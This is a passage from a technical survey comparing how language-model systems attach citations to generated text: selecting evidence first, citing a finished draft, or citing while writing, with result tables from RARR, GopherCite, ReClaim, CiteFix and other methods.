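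Mody's study is relevant to citation-first generation, but it doesn't show how much Attribute First loses. A language model that reads the documents to select from them should choose better than an embedding model that compares sentences with a question. The writing model in Mody's experiment also received only the selection, whereas Attribute First keeps the surrounding text in the prompt. This lets the model recover a name or a date that the selection left out, but it also means that selecting a span doesn't prove the model wrote from it.

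Mody's results support copying spans word for word. When a compressor summarized the sources first and the model cited the summaries, citation precision was 0.86 against the summaries but only 0.12 against the original text. These scores depend on an automatic procedure for tracing summaries back to their sources, and Mody warns that nobody has calibrated it against human judgment. The gap is still large, and a system that copies its evidence has no summaries to trace back.

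Mistakes in selection also carry into later steps. Slobodkin and colleagues concede this and reply that those steps can drop irrelevant spans, but dropping spans doesn't fix an omission or a misreading. Systems that rewrite evidence as claims can also introduce errors. Guan lists one such error among the failure modes of CAMS, where the model fills in names, times and places to make a claim stand alone and can fill in the wrong ones. For example, Passage B, about the Tarn Bridge, says "She later designed two dams in the north of the county." If the extraction step replaced "She" with the name of another engineer, every sentence built on that claim would repeat the error while citing a real line of text. CAMS checks finished sentences against the quoted spans to catch such errors, but this check can also fail.

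Requiring exact quotes can lose claims when the model miscopies the source. CAMS leaves a claim out of the summary if its software can't find the claim's quote in the document. The software found 97% of quotes with the original model and about 90% with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from 2024.

Short citations may have a drawback too. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) tested models with 8 to 120 billion parameters and found that forcing them to cite single sentences lowered attribution quality by a median of 40% compared with the best unit size, usually about a paragraph. The paper's explanation is that a single sentence often lacks context that the claim depends on. The study varied the size of the cited unit but not the order of citing and writing. Attribute First should have less of this problem because each sentence it writes can cite several spans, but the summary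 sentences whose missing detail was right next to the cited span look like the same effect.

Making several model calls takes more time and tokens than making one. The chain-of-thought variant of Attribute First took about 50 seconds per summary, against 9 for inline citation, and generated about 1,030 tokens instead of 193. The gap was smaller for question answering, at 9.6 seconds against 6.7. FRONT and CoTAR put the evidence and the answer in one output, so they add tokens but no extra calls. CAMS costs roughly eight times as much as a single call and adds 65 seconds of machine time per summary. It saves a human checker 22 seconds per claim compared with whole-document citations, so Guan calculates that it breaks even in time once someone checks three claims. The extra computation has no benefit for a summary that people only skim.

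## The case for writing the answer first and citing afterwards

When a model selects its evidence first, it can lose facts it failed to select. Writing first lets it use all its training and every document in the prompt, without having to build sentences around selected spans or insert citation markers as it goes. If the citing step then doesn't change the wording, the reader gets the same prose the model would have written without citations.

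Because the citing step starts from a complete draft, it can also search for evidence on each claim, including details that a search for the user's question would have missed. An editing step can then correct claims that the evidence contradicts and remove claims that have no evidence. The developer can use any model for the draft, even one that cites badly or that the developer can't retrain.

Gao, Dai and colleagues designed RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision) to work with any model. They also cite earlier work in which models coped better with bad search results when they sometimes ignored those results. A model required to write only from retrieved text could not do this.

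Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* describes a product that writes the answer first and adds citations afterwards. A lead model and several helper models research a question, and the lead model combines their findings into a report. A separate "CitationAgent" then goes through the report and the documents to find where citations belong.

### How RARR researches and revises a draft

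For most steps in the Tarn Bridge example, RARR uses PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and includes a few worked examples in each prompt. PaLM first writes questions about everything in the draft that might need a source. It does this three times, and RARR pools the questions. For each question, Google Search returns five web pages. RARR divides these into overlapping four-sentence snippets, and a relevance model picks the most relevant snippet.

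Gao, Dai and colleagues also tried searching with the draft's own sentences instead of questions. This worked about as well on factual answers, but worse once they removed Wikipedia from the search results. Searching with a sentence also tends to find pages that repeat its claim. When one draft claimed that California produces the most peaches, searching with that sentence found an article that agreed, while the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina.

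The revision stage takes one question and its snippet at a time. PaLM writes out the answers that the draft and the snippet imply, then judges whether they agree. If they disagree, it identifies the words that need to change and then edits the text. Software rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original. PaLM checks the revised text against the next question and its snippet.

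The agreement check prevents needless edits. One draft said that ocean currents had brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The snippet said only that ballast water is a major route for invasive marine species. With the check switched off, the editing step changed the draft to say that ballast water had brought the starfish.

If S(q, e) is the relevance of snippet e to question q, the system builds its final report from the set A of at most five snippets that maximizes

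Σᵢ max_{e ∈ A} S(qᵢ, e).

Only the best snippet counts for each question, so a second snippet on the same point adds nothing unless it is more relevant or also answers another question.

### Measuring how much of the draft survives

As in ALCE, copying defeats a measure of attribution, because an editor could score 100% by replacing the draft with any retrieved document. Gao, Dai and colleagues therefore also measure preservation, which has two parts. Human raters decide whether the revision completely preserves the intent of the original, and Pres_intent is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Software then counts the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original x into the revision y. This number is the Levenshtein distance, and it gives

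Pres_Lev = max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0).

The preservation score is the product of the two parts.

For example, a draft might read "Ada Kessler designed the Tarn Bridge, which opened in 1932.", which has 59 characters. Correcting the year changes one character, so Pres_Lev is 1 − 1/59, or 0.98. Deleting the clause about the opening instead removes 22 characters and gives a Pres_Lev of 0.63. If the user asked when the bridge opened, raters would probably decide that the deletion loses part of the intent, and preservation would then be 0. The sources fully support both revised sentences, so the two edits get the same attribution score.

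An answer-first system's draft shows what the model writes when it doesn't have to cite. Preservation makes the trade-off visible by comparing that draft with the final text to show how much had to change to get the citations. A citation-first system produces no such draft, so a researcher has to estimate the loss by comparing its output with that of another system or with a reference text. However, preservation heavily penalizes the large rewrite needed when a draft is wrong throughout, so it doesn't measure quality.

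Gao, Dai and colleagues tested RARR on 150 passages from each of three kinds of text: PaLM's answers to factual questions, PaLM's reasoning on yes-or-no questions, and conversational replies from LaMDA, a Google dialogue model. They compared it with EFEC, an editor other researchers had trained to correct errors using Wikipedia, and with LaMDA's own procedure for researching and revising a reply. The combined score is the harmonic mean of preservation and AIS after editing.

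| Text | Editor | AIS before | AIS after | Preservation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| Factual answers | LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| Factual answers | RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| Reasoning | EFEC | 24.5 | 51.7 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Reasoning | LaMDA | 15.8 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| Reasoning | RARR | 24.5 | 31.5 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
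| Conversation | EFEC | 13.2 | 48.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| Conversation | LaMDA | 16.0 | 27.1 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| Conversation | RARR | 13.2 | 28.3 | 78.1 | 41.5 |

EFEC has the highest attribution on all three kinds of text, but often because it drops sentences. One draft named the judge who led an Indian pay commission and said that the commission began in 2014 and reported in 2016. EFEC kept only the claim that it began in 2014. RARR correctly changed 2016 to 2015 and left the rest unchanged. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EFEC and LaMDA, since EFEC was trained on single sentences and LaMDA was not designed to preserve a draft.

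RARR improved attribution by only 7 to 15 points, and more than half the sentences still lacked full support afterwards. The answer-first order doesn't seem to be the limit, because when Gao, Dai and colleagues edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until every sentence had support, preservation was still 88%. The drafts also came from 2022 models writing without documents, so current models would probably give RARR better drafts to work from.

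### Where RARR's edits fail

RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. Some of these need no source and are so obvious that web pages rarely state them, such as "Video games require electricity", an example from Gao, Dai and colleagues. Others are hallucinations that the system should delete, but it is hard to tell the two apart automatically. Gao, Dai and colleagues suggest marking the unsupported parts, because readers could otherwise assume that the sources listed beside the text cover all of it.

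A correct edit can also leave the text inconsistent. In one draft, Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number to four but left the conclusion that one hand is enough. This may partly explain why revision affected the two kinds of PaLM text differently. After revision, the short answers that PaLM extracted from the factual texts were about 5% more accurate, but accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell slightly with every editor, by up to 2.6%.

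Later answer-first systems differ mainly in what they are allowed to change. Some add citations without changing the text, some correct citations the model has already written, and some rewrite the text as well.

### Attaching citations to a finished text

If a system only adds citations, preservation is perfect by definition, but the system still has to find support for what the model wrote. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence that it often can, at least when the model had good sources in its prompt. The researchers tested 14 models on 222 clinical questions, giving them the relevant sections of four medical guidelines and requiring a word-for-word quote after every claim.

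Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then took claims with partial support and searched the same guideline sections for the missing evidence. It found enough for 316 more of Claude's claims, which raised the share with full support to 85.1%. The share rose from 33.1% to 88.4% for Kimi K3 and from 75.6% to 92.7% for GPT-5.4. Most of the unsupported details therefore had a source in the prompt. The models had failed to quote it while writing, but a search that started from the finished claim found it.

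The true gain may be smaller, because Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash both to find the extra evidence and to judge whether it was sufficient. They checked the model's ordinary verdicts on support against two human annotators and found good agreement, but they report no such check for this second search. They also found that most models did better when the prompt told them to support every point of a claim, so a second pass isn't the only remedy.

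The second search used a language model that read the claim and the sections together. Citing the passage most similar to the claim takes less compute, but a passage can share most of a claim's words and meaning without supporting it. For example, "The Tarn Bridge opened to traffic in May 1931" is very similar to a claim that the bridge opened in 1932, but contradicts it. Negation causes the same problem. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives the Czech sentences for "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work" as a pair likely to get a high similarity score.

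A search by similarity can also rank a text that repeats a claim above the text that contains the evidence for it. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) gives an example from astronomy. The claim that superwinds don't blow in low-metallicity environments appears in two papers in almost the same words, and both should cite a 1991 paper by Bowen that contains the evidence. A similarity search for a source for the first paper's sentence is likely to rank the second paper's sentence above Bowen's paper, in which case the reader gets a citation to someone else's summary of the evidence.

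Both cases are easier to spot than a passage that supports almost the whole claim. In one of the clinical answers, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The quote supports the advice, the dose and the purpose, but it doesn't mention the twelfth week. Of the 645 claims Claude wrote with at least one genuine quote, 399 had only partial support and two had none. With a capable model, then, the usual problem is a quote on the right subject that lacks a detail from the claim, and a similarity score is poorly suited to detect this.

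An entailment classifier directly tests whether passages support a statement. Some statements need several sources, so the classifier has to test combinations of passages as well as single ones. With five passages, there are 31 possibilities for each statement.

Some systems don't check whether their citations support the text. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a program that writes fact-checking articles and then tidies their citations with fixed rules. If an article names a source file but never cites it, the program adds the file to the citations without linking it to any claim. The paper says that this step is meant to improve the automatic scores and doesn't verify support. A high citation score after such processing is weak evidence that a reader could check the text.

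### Correcting citations that are already there

A model that cites as it writes sometimes cites the wrong source even when the right one is in its prompt. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) examined a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. For one commercial model, Model C, about 80% of the facts that readers couldn't verify from the cited source did appear in another retrieved document. Deleting every fact with a bad citation would therefore have removed mostly facts that the documents supported.

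CiteFix divides the answer into facts, using the existing citations as boundaries. It scores every retrieved document by its similarity to each fact, then replaces the fact's citations with the same number of top-scoring documents. Maheshwari and colleagues tested several scoring methods on Model C's answers to 50 questions, and human auditors judged the results. An answer counted as accurate only if it scored at least 0.8 on each of five measures of relevance, correctness and completeness and had at most one invented fact. The gains below are relative to Model C without correction. Nine in ten facts took no longer than the time shown.

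| How CiteFix matches a fact to a document | Accurate answers | Facts correctly cited | Seconds per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | +12.7% | +12% | 0.014 |
| Shared words, plus the document's match with the question | +15.5% | +13.6% | 0.015 |
| BERTScore | +2.6% | +3.2% | 0.389 |
| BERTScore with a model trained for the task | +15.8% | +13.7% | 0.389 |
| Asking a language model | +1.9% | +7% | 1.586 |

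The trained model learned from facts that were each paired with one document that supports the fact and one that doesn't. Some of the unsupportive documents were on a similar topic to the supportive one, so the model had to learn more than topic. This is probably why it did much better than ordinary BERTScore. Counting shared words did almost as well as the trained model and took a small fraction of the time.

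With so few questions, a gain of 15.8% is at most about six more accurate answers. The best method also depended on the model that wrote the answer. For Model B, which cited better to begin with, combining shared words with the question's match cut its lead over uncorrected Model C from 21% to 10.5%. Correcting good citations by similarity can make them worse. CiteFix also never removes a citation without replacing it, so an invented fact keeps a reference.

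The Generate-then-Refine method in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* can add, remove or keep citations. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reads each statement with its references and returns only the numbers of the references to cite, so the text can't change. To make training examples, the researchers removed the citations from existing answers, tried every combination of references for each statement and used an entailment classifier to find the combinations that supported it.

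The gains were often large, especially for models that cited badly. For Llama 2 7B on ASQA, ALCE's citation F1 rose from 24.8 to 52.0. For a GLM-4 model that the researchers had trained to cite, precision rose from 41.8 to 72.2 and recall from 61.6 to 65.9. But recall sometimes fell. On another set of questions, Llama 3 8B gained 8.6 points of precision but lost 3.6 of recall because some statements lost citations they needed.

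The same kind of classifier both helped create the training examples and scored the results, so the refining model might only have learned to score well on that classifier. To test this, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to score two models. Its scores differed from the classifier's but also showed an improvement. The models they tried as refiners with only a few examples in the prompt made the citations worse, so training was necessary.

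### Checking and rewriting the draft

Systems that are allowed to change the text can also deal with claims that no source supports. VeriCite (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) begins with a draft that already has inline citations. It uses the TRUE classifier to check each statement against the passages cited for it, and discards the statements that fail. The model then selects the useful retrieved passages and uses each one separately to answer the question. The classifier checks these answers too, and the system labels each statement that passes with its source passage. Finally, the model merges the remaining statements from the draft and the answers into one text, with instructions to remove repetition and preserve meaning.

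VeriCite thus combines both orders, since it checks a finished draft but also gathers verified evidence with citations before writing the final text. With Llama 3 8B on ASQA, it scored 77.7 on citation F1 and 41.6 on correctness, compared with 69.5 and 38.4 for ordinary inline citation. When Qian and colleagues removed the classifier, citation F1 dropped to 68.9 but correctness stayed at 41.6. So on these factual questions, discarding unsupported statements improved the citations without reducing correctness.

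The results on ELI5's how and why questions show the risk of deleting sentences. For all five models, VeriCite raised citation F1 by 8 to 21 points over inline citation but lowered correctness by 1.4 to 2.2 points, a substantial loss when the scores started between only 11.3 and 15.7. Correctness probably fell because explanations often rely on general knowledge that no retrieved passage states, so the classifier rejects true and useful sentences. Qian and colleagues didn't repeat the ELI5 test without the classifier, so the loss could also come from the final merging step.

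ALCE also uses TRUE to compute its citation scores, which could favor a system that uses TRUE as a filter. This overlap probably explains little of the gain. Qian and colleagues replaced TRUE with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model, on 200 ASQA questions. Citation F1 was 79.2, compared to 80.1 with TRUE.

*Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to long technical reports. The system searches the web, writes a report with citations and divides it into short claims. A reasoning model checks each claim against summaries of the sources that its paragraph cites, and then against their full text if the summaries don't seem to support it. Another model receives the unsupported claims, the reasons for rejecting them and the whole section. It corrects claims that are only imprecise and removes the rest. Access to the whole section should help it avoid inconsistencies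 like the one in RARR's text about Homer Simpson. A last step changes any headings that no longer fit.

| Reports by Wyvern | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 60.9 | 73.8 |
| Citation recall, cited claims only | 84.3 | 94.6 |
| Citation precision | 67.2 | 75.5 |

On average across 27 reports, almost all cited claims ended up with support, and the lower overall recall implies that roughly a fifth of the claims still had no citation.

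Motetti and colleagues also asked researchers to judge reports on topics they had chosen themselves, and 23 of 27 returned the questionnaire. The respondents rated the factuality of Wyvern's reports 4.22 out of 5 on average. Most also found the reports more useful than those from three other systems, though the share was only 62.5% for one of the three. The raters saw only the revised reports, and the other systems differ from Wyvern in much more than the checking step. Motetti and colleagues also report no preservation score, so some of the gain in citation recall could come from deleting true and useful claims.

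## The case for citing while writing

Selecting evidence before writing and adding citations to a finished draft both take extra computation. A model that cites as it writes needs only one call, so it usually finishes sooner.

Citing while writing also lets the reader start sooner. Many chat products stream their answers, displaying the text while the model is still producing it. With inline citation, each sentence arrives with its source and nothing changes afterwards. A system like RARR must either withhold the draft until it has checked it or show text that it may later correct. *Cite Before You Speak* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon's researchers chose inline citation for a shopping assistant partly because adding citations afterwards would increase the delay.

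Inline citation may also improve the text. The model writes with every document in its context, so no fact can be lost in a selection step. The instruction to cite every statement is also in the prompt from the start, so it can affect every word and make unsourced claims less likely.

### Why the position of a marker matters

A model writes a citation marker such as "[2]" as it writes any other text, by predicting each token from the text so far. The brackets and the number may be separate tokens. Worked examples or training make an opening bracket likely at the end of a sentence. This process doesn't include looking up the passage, so the model can write the wrong number or one that belongs to no passage. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai et al., 2026) describes both errors.

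Let x be the question and the passages, s a sentence and m its marker. If the marker comes last, the probability of the pair is

P(s, m | x) = P(s | x) · P(m | s, x).

The first factor doesn't contain m, so the marker has no influence on the sentence. If the model first copies a quote q, the probability is

P(q, s | x) = P(q | x) · P(s | q, x),

and the sentence now depends on the quote. Suppose a model has just written that the Tarn Bridge opened in 1932. No marker can change the year, and the best the model can do is leave the marker out. If it had first copied "opened to traffic in May 1931", the correct year would have been a much likelier continuation.

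A citation marker can affect the next sentence because it is then part of the model's input, while the instruction to cite can affect every sentence, including the first.

### The claim, then the quote

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, which is built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite writes a claim, then the title of a web page, then a quote from that page. While it writes the quote, software restricts it to tokens that match the source, so every quote appears word for word in the source.

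Because the claim comes first, the quote can't shape it, and Menick and colleagues say they don't try to guarantee that the evidence was the reason for the claim. But this order is useful in practice because the system can score a claim without considering its evidence and can find a quote for a claim that someone else supplies.

Human raters judged whether an answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Gopher first learned the format from about 5,000 answers that raters had approved. A second model, the reward model, learned from 33,242 rated pairs to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then trained Gopher to write answers that the reward model scored highly. At its best settings, the system draws 16 or 64 candidate answers, each based on one page of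 Google results, and returns the highest-scoring one.

The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported, for 115 factual questions from Google users and 121 questions from ELI5. Most margins of error are 6 to 8 points.

| Version | Factual questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher with examples in the prompt, writes its own quotes | – | 20.7 |
| Gopher with examples in the prompt, software matches quotes to the answer | – | 42.1 |
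| Trained on approved answers, first candidate | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| With reinforcement learning, first candidate | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Trained on approved answers, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| With reinforcement learning, best of 64 (factual) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Human answer and evidence | 83.5 | – |

Before training, Gopher did half as well when it wrote its own quotes as when software searched for the sentences closest to its answer. The comparison slightly favors the search, because it chose among eight answers by how well they matched a source. But even after reinforcement learning, the first candidate scored 46.3, about the same as the search. The large gains came from generating many candidates and ranking them, which is slower than a single pass. GopherCite is therefore better evidence for attaching a checkable quote to each answer than for citing in one pass.

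The system can also use the reward model's score to decide when to decline to answer. When it attempted only the 70% of questions with the best scores, over 90% of its answers to factual questions and over 80% of its ELI5 answers were plausible and supported.

Requiring quotes can also make answers worse. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages such errors. A true answer has nothing to quote if no page says that Red Bull can't make people grow wings.

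### The quote, then the claim

In *Ground Every Sentence*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024) present ReClaim, a system that quotes its evidence before writing each claim. Its output is a sequence r_1, c_1, r_2, c_2, …, r_n, c_n, where each reference r is one or more sentences copied from the passages and each claim c is the part of the answer based on it. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) describes ReClaim as generating the claim before the evidence, but the original paper's formula and training examples show the reverse. If Yeginbergen and colleagues built their ReClaim baseline the way they describe it, their scores for it are for a different design.

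ReClaim is both inline and citation-first, because it cites as it writes but picks each source before writing the claim. Attribute First selects all its evidence before writing anything, whereas ReClaim can choose each new reference based on what is already in the answer.

To keep the references genuine, software splits the passages into sentences and stores them in a prefix tree, where sentences with the same opening share a branch. The model can choose only tokens that continue a branch. In the bridge example, one sentence begins "The Tarn Bridge opened" and another "The engineer Ada Kessler". After "The", the model can choose "Tarn" or "engineer", and after "engineer" the rest of the sentence is fixed. When the sentence ends, the model either copies another sentence or starts writing the claim.

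Xia and colleagues trained two versions. In the first, a single model writes references and claims with the passages in its prompt throughout. The second version alternates between two models. The reference model receives the question, the passages and the output so far, and produces

p(r_{i+1} | prompt, r_1, c_1, …, r_i, c_i).

The claim model receives only the output so far, including the new reference:

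p(c_{i+1} | r_1, c_1, …, r_i, c_i, r_{i+1}).

The model that writes the answer isn't given the passages, so it can use only the facts from them that the reference model has quoted. It can still add something from its training.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. "Support" is the percentage of claims that a classifier judges to be entailed by their citations, and correctness is measured as in ALCE. ExpertQA contains questions written by specialists in 32 fields.

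| Method | Support: ASQA | Support: ELI5 | Support: ExpertQA | Correctness: ASQA | Correctness: ELI5 | Correctness: ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers after statements, prompted | 54.7 | 42.8 | 51.4 | 55.2 | 20.5 | 20.2 |
| ReClaim, prompted | 77.7 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 50.7 | 17.9 | 12.6 |
| ReClaim, one trained model | 68.2 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 53.3 | 19.9 | 16.4 |
| ReClaim, two trained models | 92.1 | 89.9 | 90.1 | 53.5 | 17.8 | 14.0 |

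Quoting first seems to help even without training, but the prompted version had no prefix tree, and only 72% to 78% of its quoted text matched the passages. Some of its claims were therefore counted as supported because they agreed with altered quotes. The single trained model always quoted accurately, but only about 70% of its claims followed from the quotes. Huang and colleagues found the same mismatch when they trained FRONT. The share of claims supported by the quotes reached 90% only when the claim model could no longer see the passages.

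The claim model accounts for most of the improvement. When a trained claim model used references from an untrained model, support was between 84% and 90%. But giving the claim model too little context makes the answer worse. When an untrained model summarized each reference without seeing the earlier claims, support rose to between 94% and 98%, but MAUVE on ASQA was 29, compared with 88 for the two trained models, and correctness dropped to 33.0.

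Xia and colleagues used an entailment classifier both to filter the training examples and to score the results, and that overlap may explain part of the trained versions' advantage. The two-model version was also less correct on ExpertQA, scoring 14.0 compared with 20.2 for ordinary inline citation. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of text that each claim can use. High support is also weak evidence that an answer is useful. The ELI5 results in the table used passages that ALCE's developers had picked because they contained the answers. With ordinary search results, ReClaim's correctness fell from 17.8 to 6.5, while support fell only from 89.9% to 89.4%.

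ReClaim's citations are about a fifth as long as those of ordinary inline citation, so a reader has less to check. But the model has to write out every quote, which often more than doubles its output and uses up some of the time saved by generating in a single pass. Every claim must also follow a reference, which is awkward for transitions and for conclusions that combine several sources.

### A demand for citations in a shopping assistant

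Despite its title, *Cite Before You Speak* has the model write a statement first and then add a citation marker, all in one pass. Customers can click on a source below the answer to read the original review or product description.

Zeng and colleagues compared prompts for an internal Amazon model. The "guided" prompt had instructions and worked examples for answering shopping questions, but did not ask for citations. The "citation" prompt told the model to cite the sources of its statements. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, then divided each answer into claims and checked whether any of the retrieved evidence supported them.

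On real customer queries, the share of supported claims rose from 83.86% with the guided prompt to 95.46% with the citation prompt, a relative increase of 13.83%, which is the paper's headline figure. Only 41.1% of the evidence retrieved for these queries was relevant. On a synthetic test that asked about the pros and cons of many products, where nearly all the reviews should have been relevant, the share of supported claims rose only from 96.52% to 98.65%. Asking for citations thus made more difference when much of the evidence was irrelevant.

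A separate test used 60 real queries for which the retriever had found nothing relevant. For example, a customer might ask for reviews by people who had owned a product for over a year when no review mentioned owning it that long. With the citation prompt, every answer indicated that the information was missing. With the guided prompt, only 36.67% of the answers fully matched the product facts. These are different measures, so the difference between them doesn't show the size of the improvement. Zeng and colleagues also don't report how often the citation prompt led the model to refuse questions it could have answered. A model can raise its share of supported claims by saying less, and the paper doesn't compare how much information the two prompts' answers to real queries contained.

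The citations were much less reliable than the text. On real queries, 52.48% of sentences had a citation, and 71.13% of the citations were correct. Every citation was correct in 50.07% of the cited sentences, or only about 26% of all sentences. The test is strict, because each source has to support the whole sentence by itself. Some sentences, such as refusals, also need no citation. Reducing the evidence from 24 items to 5 raised the share of correct citations slightly, to 74.77%, but fewer sentences had a citation.

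The instruction to cite is more likely than the citation markers to have improved the text, because the model read it before writing anything. A marker can't improve the statement before it, and almost three in ten of these markers were wrong. If the instruction is the cause, a developer could keep it, discard the markers and cite the finished text in a second step, though this would add some delay.

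Because the assistant used one prompt for several features, adding the citation instruction also made other features worse and produced citations where none belonged. The engineers moved the instruction to the end of the prompt and stored the model's computations for it separately, so that the system could leave it out for other features without reprocessing the whole prompt.

Amazon then ran a two-week trial with more than 10 million customers, half of whom received the new answers. Engagement with the assistant rose by 3% to 10%, depending on where in the shopping service it appeared. The trial was large and tested a product in real use, but engagement doesn't measure whether customers opened the sources or got more accurate answers. The new version also seems to have combined better-supported text with visible sources, so the trial can't separate their effects.

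### Training a model to cite in one pass

Asking for citations can make the answer itself worse. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2024) tested this on questions and summaries about long documents. Each prompt numbered its sentences, gave one worked example and asked for an answer with the numbers of the supporting sentences. GPT-4o then rated the answers with the citations removed. Asking for citations lowered GPT-4o's own score from 78.2 to 69.4, so it kept 88% of its correctness. It kept only 75% on government reports, while Claude 3 Sonnet kept 99% overall. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to the citation format, which differs from the text the models saw in training.

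Fine-tuning mostly removed this drawback. Zhang and colleagues trained two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on 44,600 examples. Their citation F1 scores were 72.0 and 69.2, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o, and the passages they cited were less than half as long as GPT-4o's. Correctness with citations was 107% and 109% of correctness without them. Part of the larger model's gain comes from a low score without citations. With citations it scored 70.4, about the same as the 70.8 that GLM-4-9B-chat, a related model, scored without citing.

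The training examples came from an answer-first process. A model wrote a question and an answer, searched the document for passages that matched the answer, and narrowed these down to the supporting sentences. ReClaim's examples were made in a similar way. A large model found supporting sentences for existing answers, and Xia and colleagues then put the quotes first. Answer-first citation is therefore useful for teaching models to cite in other orders, and its slowness matters less here because the examples are made only once.

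Yu and colleagues also found that training a model on answers with citations made it correct less often than training it on the same kind of answers without them. To address this, their system, C2-Cite, replaces the ordinary citation marker, a number with little meaning of its own, with a single token whose vector is the average of the vectors for all the words in the cited document. The marker then carries some of the document's content when the model reads its own earlier text. At each step, a small classifier determines whether an ordinary word or a citation should come next. For a citation, the system picks the document whose vector best fits the model's current state.

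The training also pushes the model to give weight to earlier markers as it writes, especially recent ones. Without this part of the training, correctness on ASQA fell from 48.8 to 46.3 and citation F1 from 75.3 to 70.4. When the markers lacked document content, correctness fell to 40.9 and citation F1 to 48.8. So markers can help with later sentences if they carry content and the model has learned to use them. Plain numbers may help much less. In an unmodified model, Yu and colleagues saw little connection between the sentences on either side of a marker.

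C2-Cite also processed more questions per second than FRONT and the planning system by Fierro and colleagues, both of which generate extra text before the answer. Its average citation F1 was 53.2, compared with 50.3 for FRONT.

*Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) presents LoDIT, a method that cites documents without making the model interrupt its prose to write citation markers. LoDIT puts a label such as "AA" or "BB" before and after each document. To predict the next word, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The labels are tokens too, so they get scores even when the model writes an ordinary word. LoDIT records the labels' scores at every step and cites a document if its label scores above a threshold for more than 75% of the tokens in a sentence. The citation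 is ready when the sentence ends.

The raw label scores are unreliable because models favor some labels whatever the documents contain, so Albarede and colleagues trained the model to give higher scores to the labels of documents that the training answers cite. Their evaluation averages correctness, citation quality and the ability to refuse unanswerable questions. On ASQA, the average was 70.9 with this training and 55.1 without it, while the same base model trained to write its citations scored 67.8. LoDIT also had the higher average on QAMPARI and ELI5, but its citations alone were better only on ELI5. It took about 0.4 seconds per ASQA question, roughly half as long as a method that runs the model both with and without the documents. Albarede and colleagues interpret the label scores as a document's causal influence on each word, but the model learned them from examples of good citations,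 so they may only show which document fits the sentence.

Commercial systems don't always cite while writing, even when they stream their answers. Cohere's developer guide, *RAG Citations*, describes two citation modes, "fast" and "accurate". In accurate mode, which is the default, the model writes the whole answer before adding citations to particular segments. The guide says that this may be slightly slower but matches the citations more precisely to the final text. Oracle, which also offers Cohere's models, describes fast mode as quicker but possibly less precise.

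## Whether choosing sources first makes the text worse

In the 2024 test of Attribute First, raters saw two kinds of cited text and no uncited text, so we can't tell from the method's high fluency scores whether choosing sources first makes the text worse. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) compared cited with uncited text directly in *LAQuer*, but only with automatic scores. Three of them had also developed Attribute First, so the comparison isn't independent.

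### Three ways to write from the same documents

LAQuer stands for Localized Attribution Queries, a task in which a reader highlights part of a finished text and a system finds the source spans that support it. For example, a reader of an answer about labels on genetically modified food might want to check only the words "They deserve to know what they are eating". A citation for the whole sentence also covers its claim that labels could reduce confusion, which a different article supports.

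The texts came from three generators. One wrote without citations, one used ALCE's prompt for inline citation and cited whole documents, and one was the chain-of-thought variant of Attribute First. All three worked on the 65 sets of news articles and 45 questions from the 2024 test. In the table, METEOR is another score of shared words, and BLEURT is a later version of the trained scorer. The "±" gives the standard error, which is how much an average would typically vary with a different sample of documents. Hirsch and colleagues don't report it for METEOR or MAUVE.

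| Task | Measure | No citations | Inline citation | Attribute First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | ROUGE-L | 19.2 ± 0.6 | 19.4 ± 0.6 | 21.1 ± 0.7 |
| Summaries | METEOR | 28.3 | 27.3 | 29.7 |
| Summaries | BERTScore | 86.4 ± 0.2 | 86.1 ± 0.2 | 86.6 ± 0.2 |
| Summaries | BLEURT | 43.0 ± 0.7 | 38.2 ± 0.8 | 41.1 ± 0.9 |
| Summaries | MAUVE | 59.8 | 63.7 | 84.9 |
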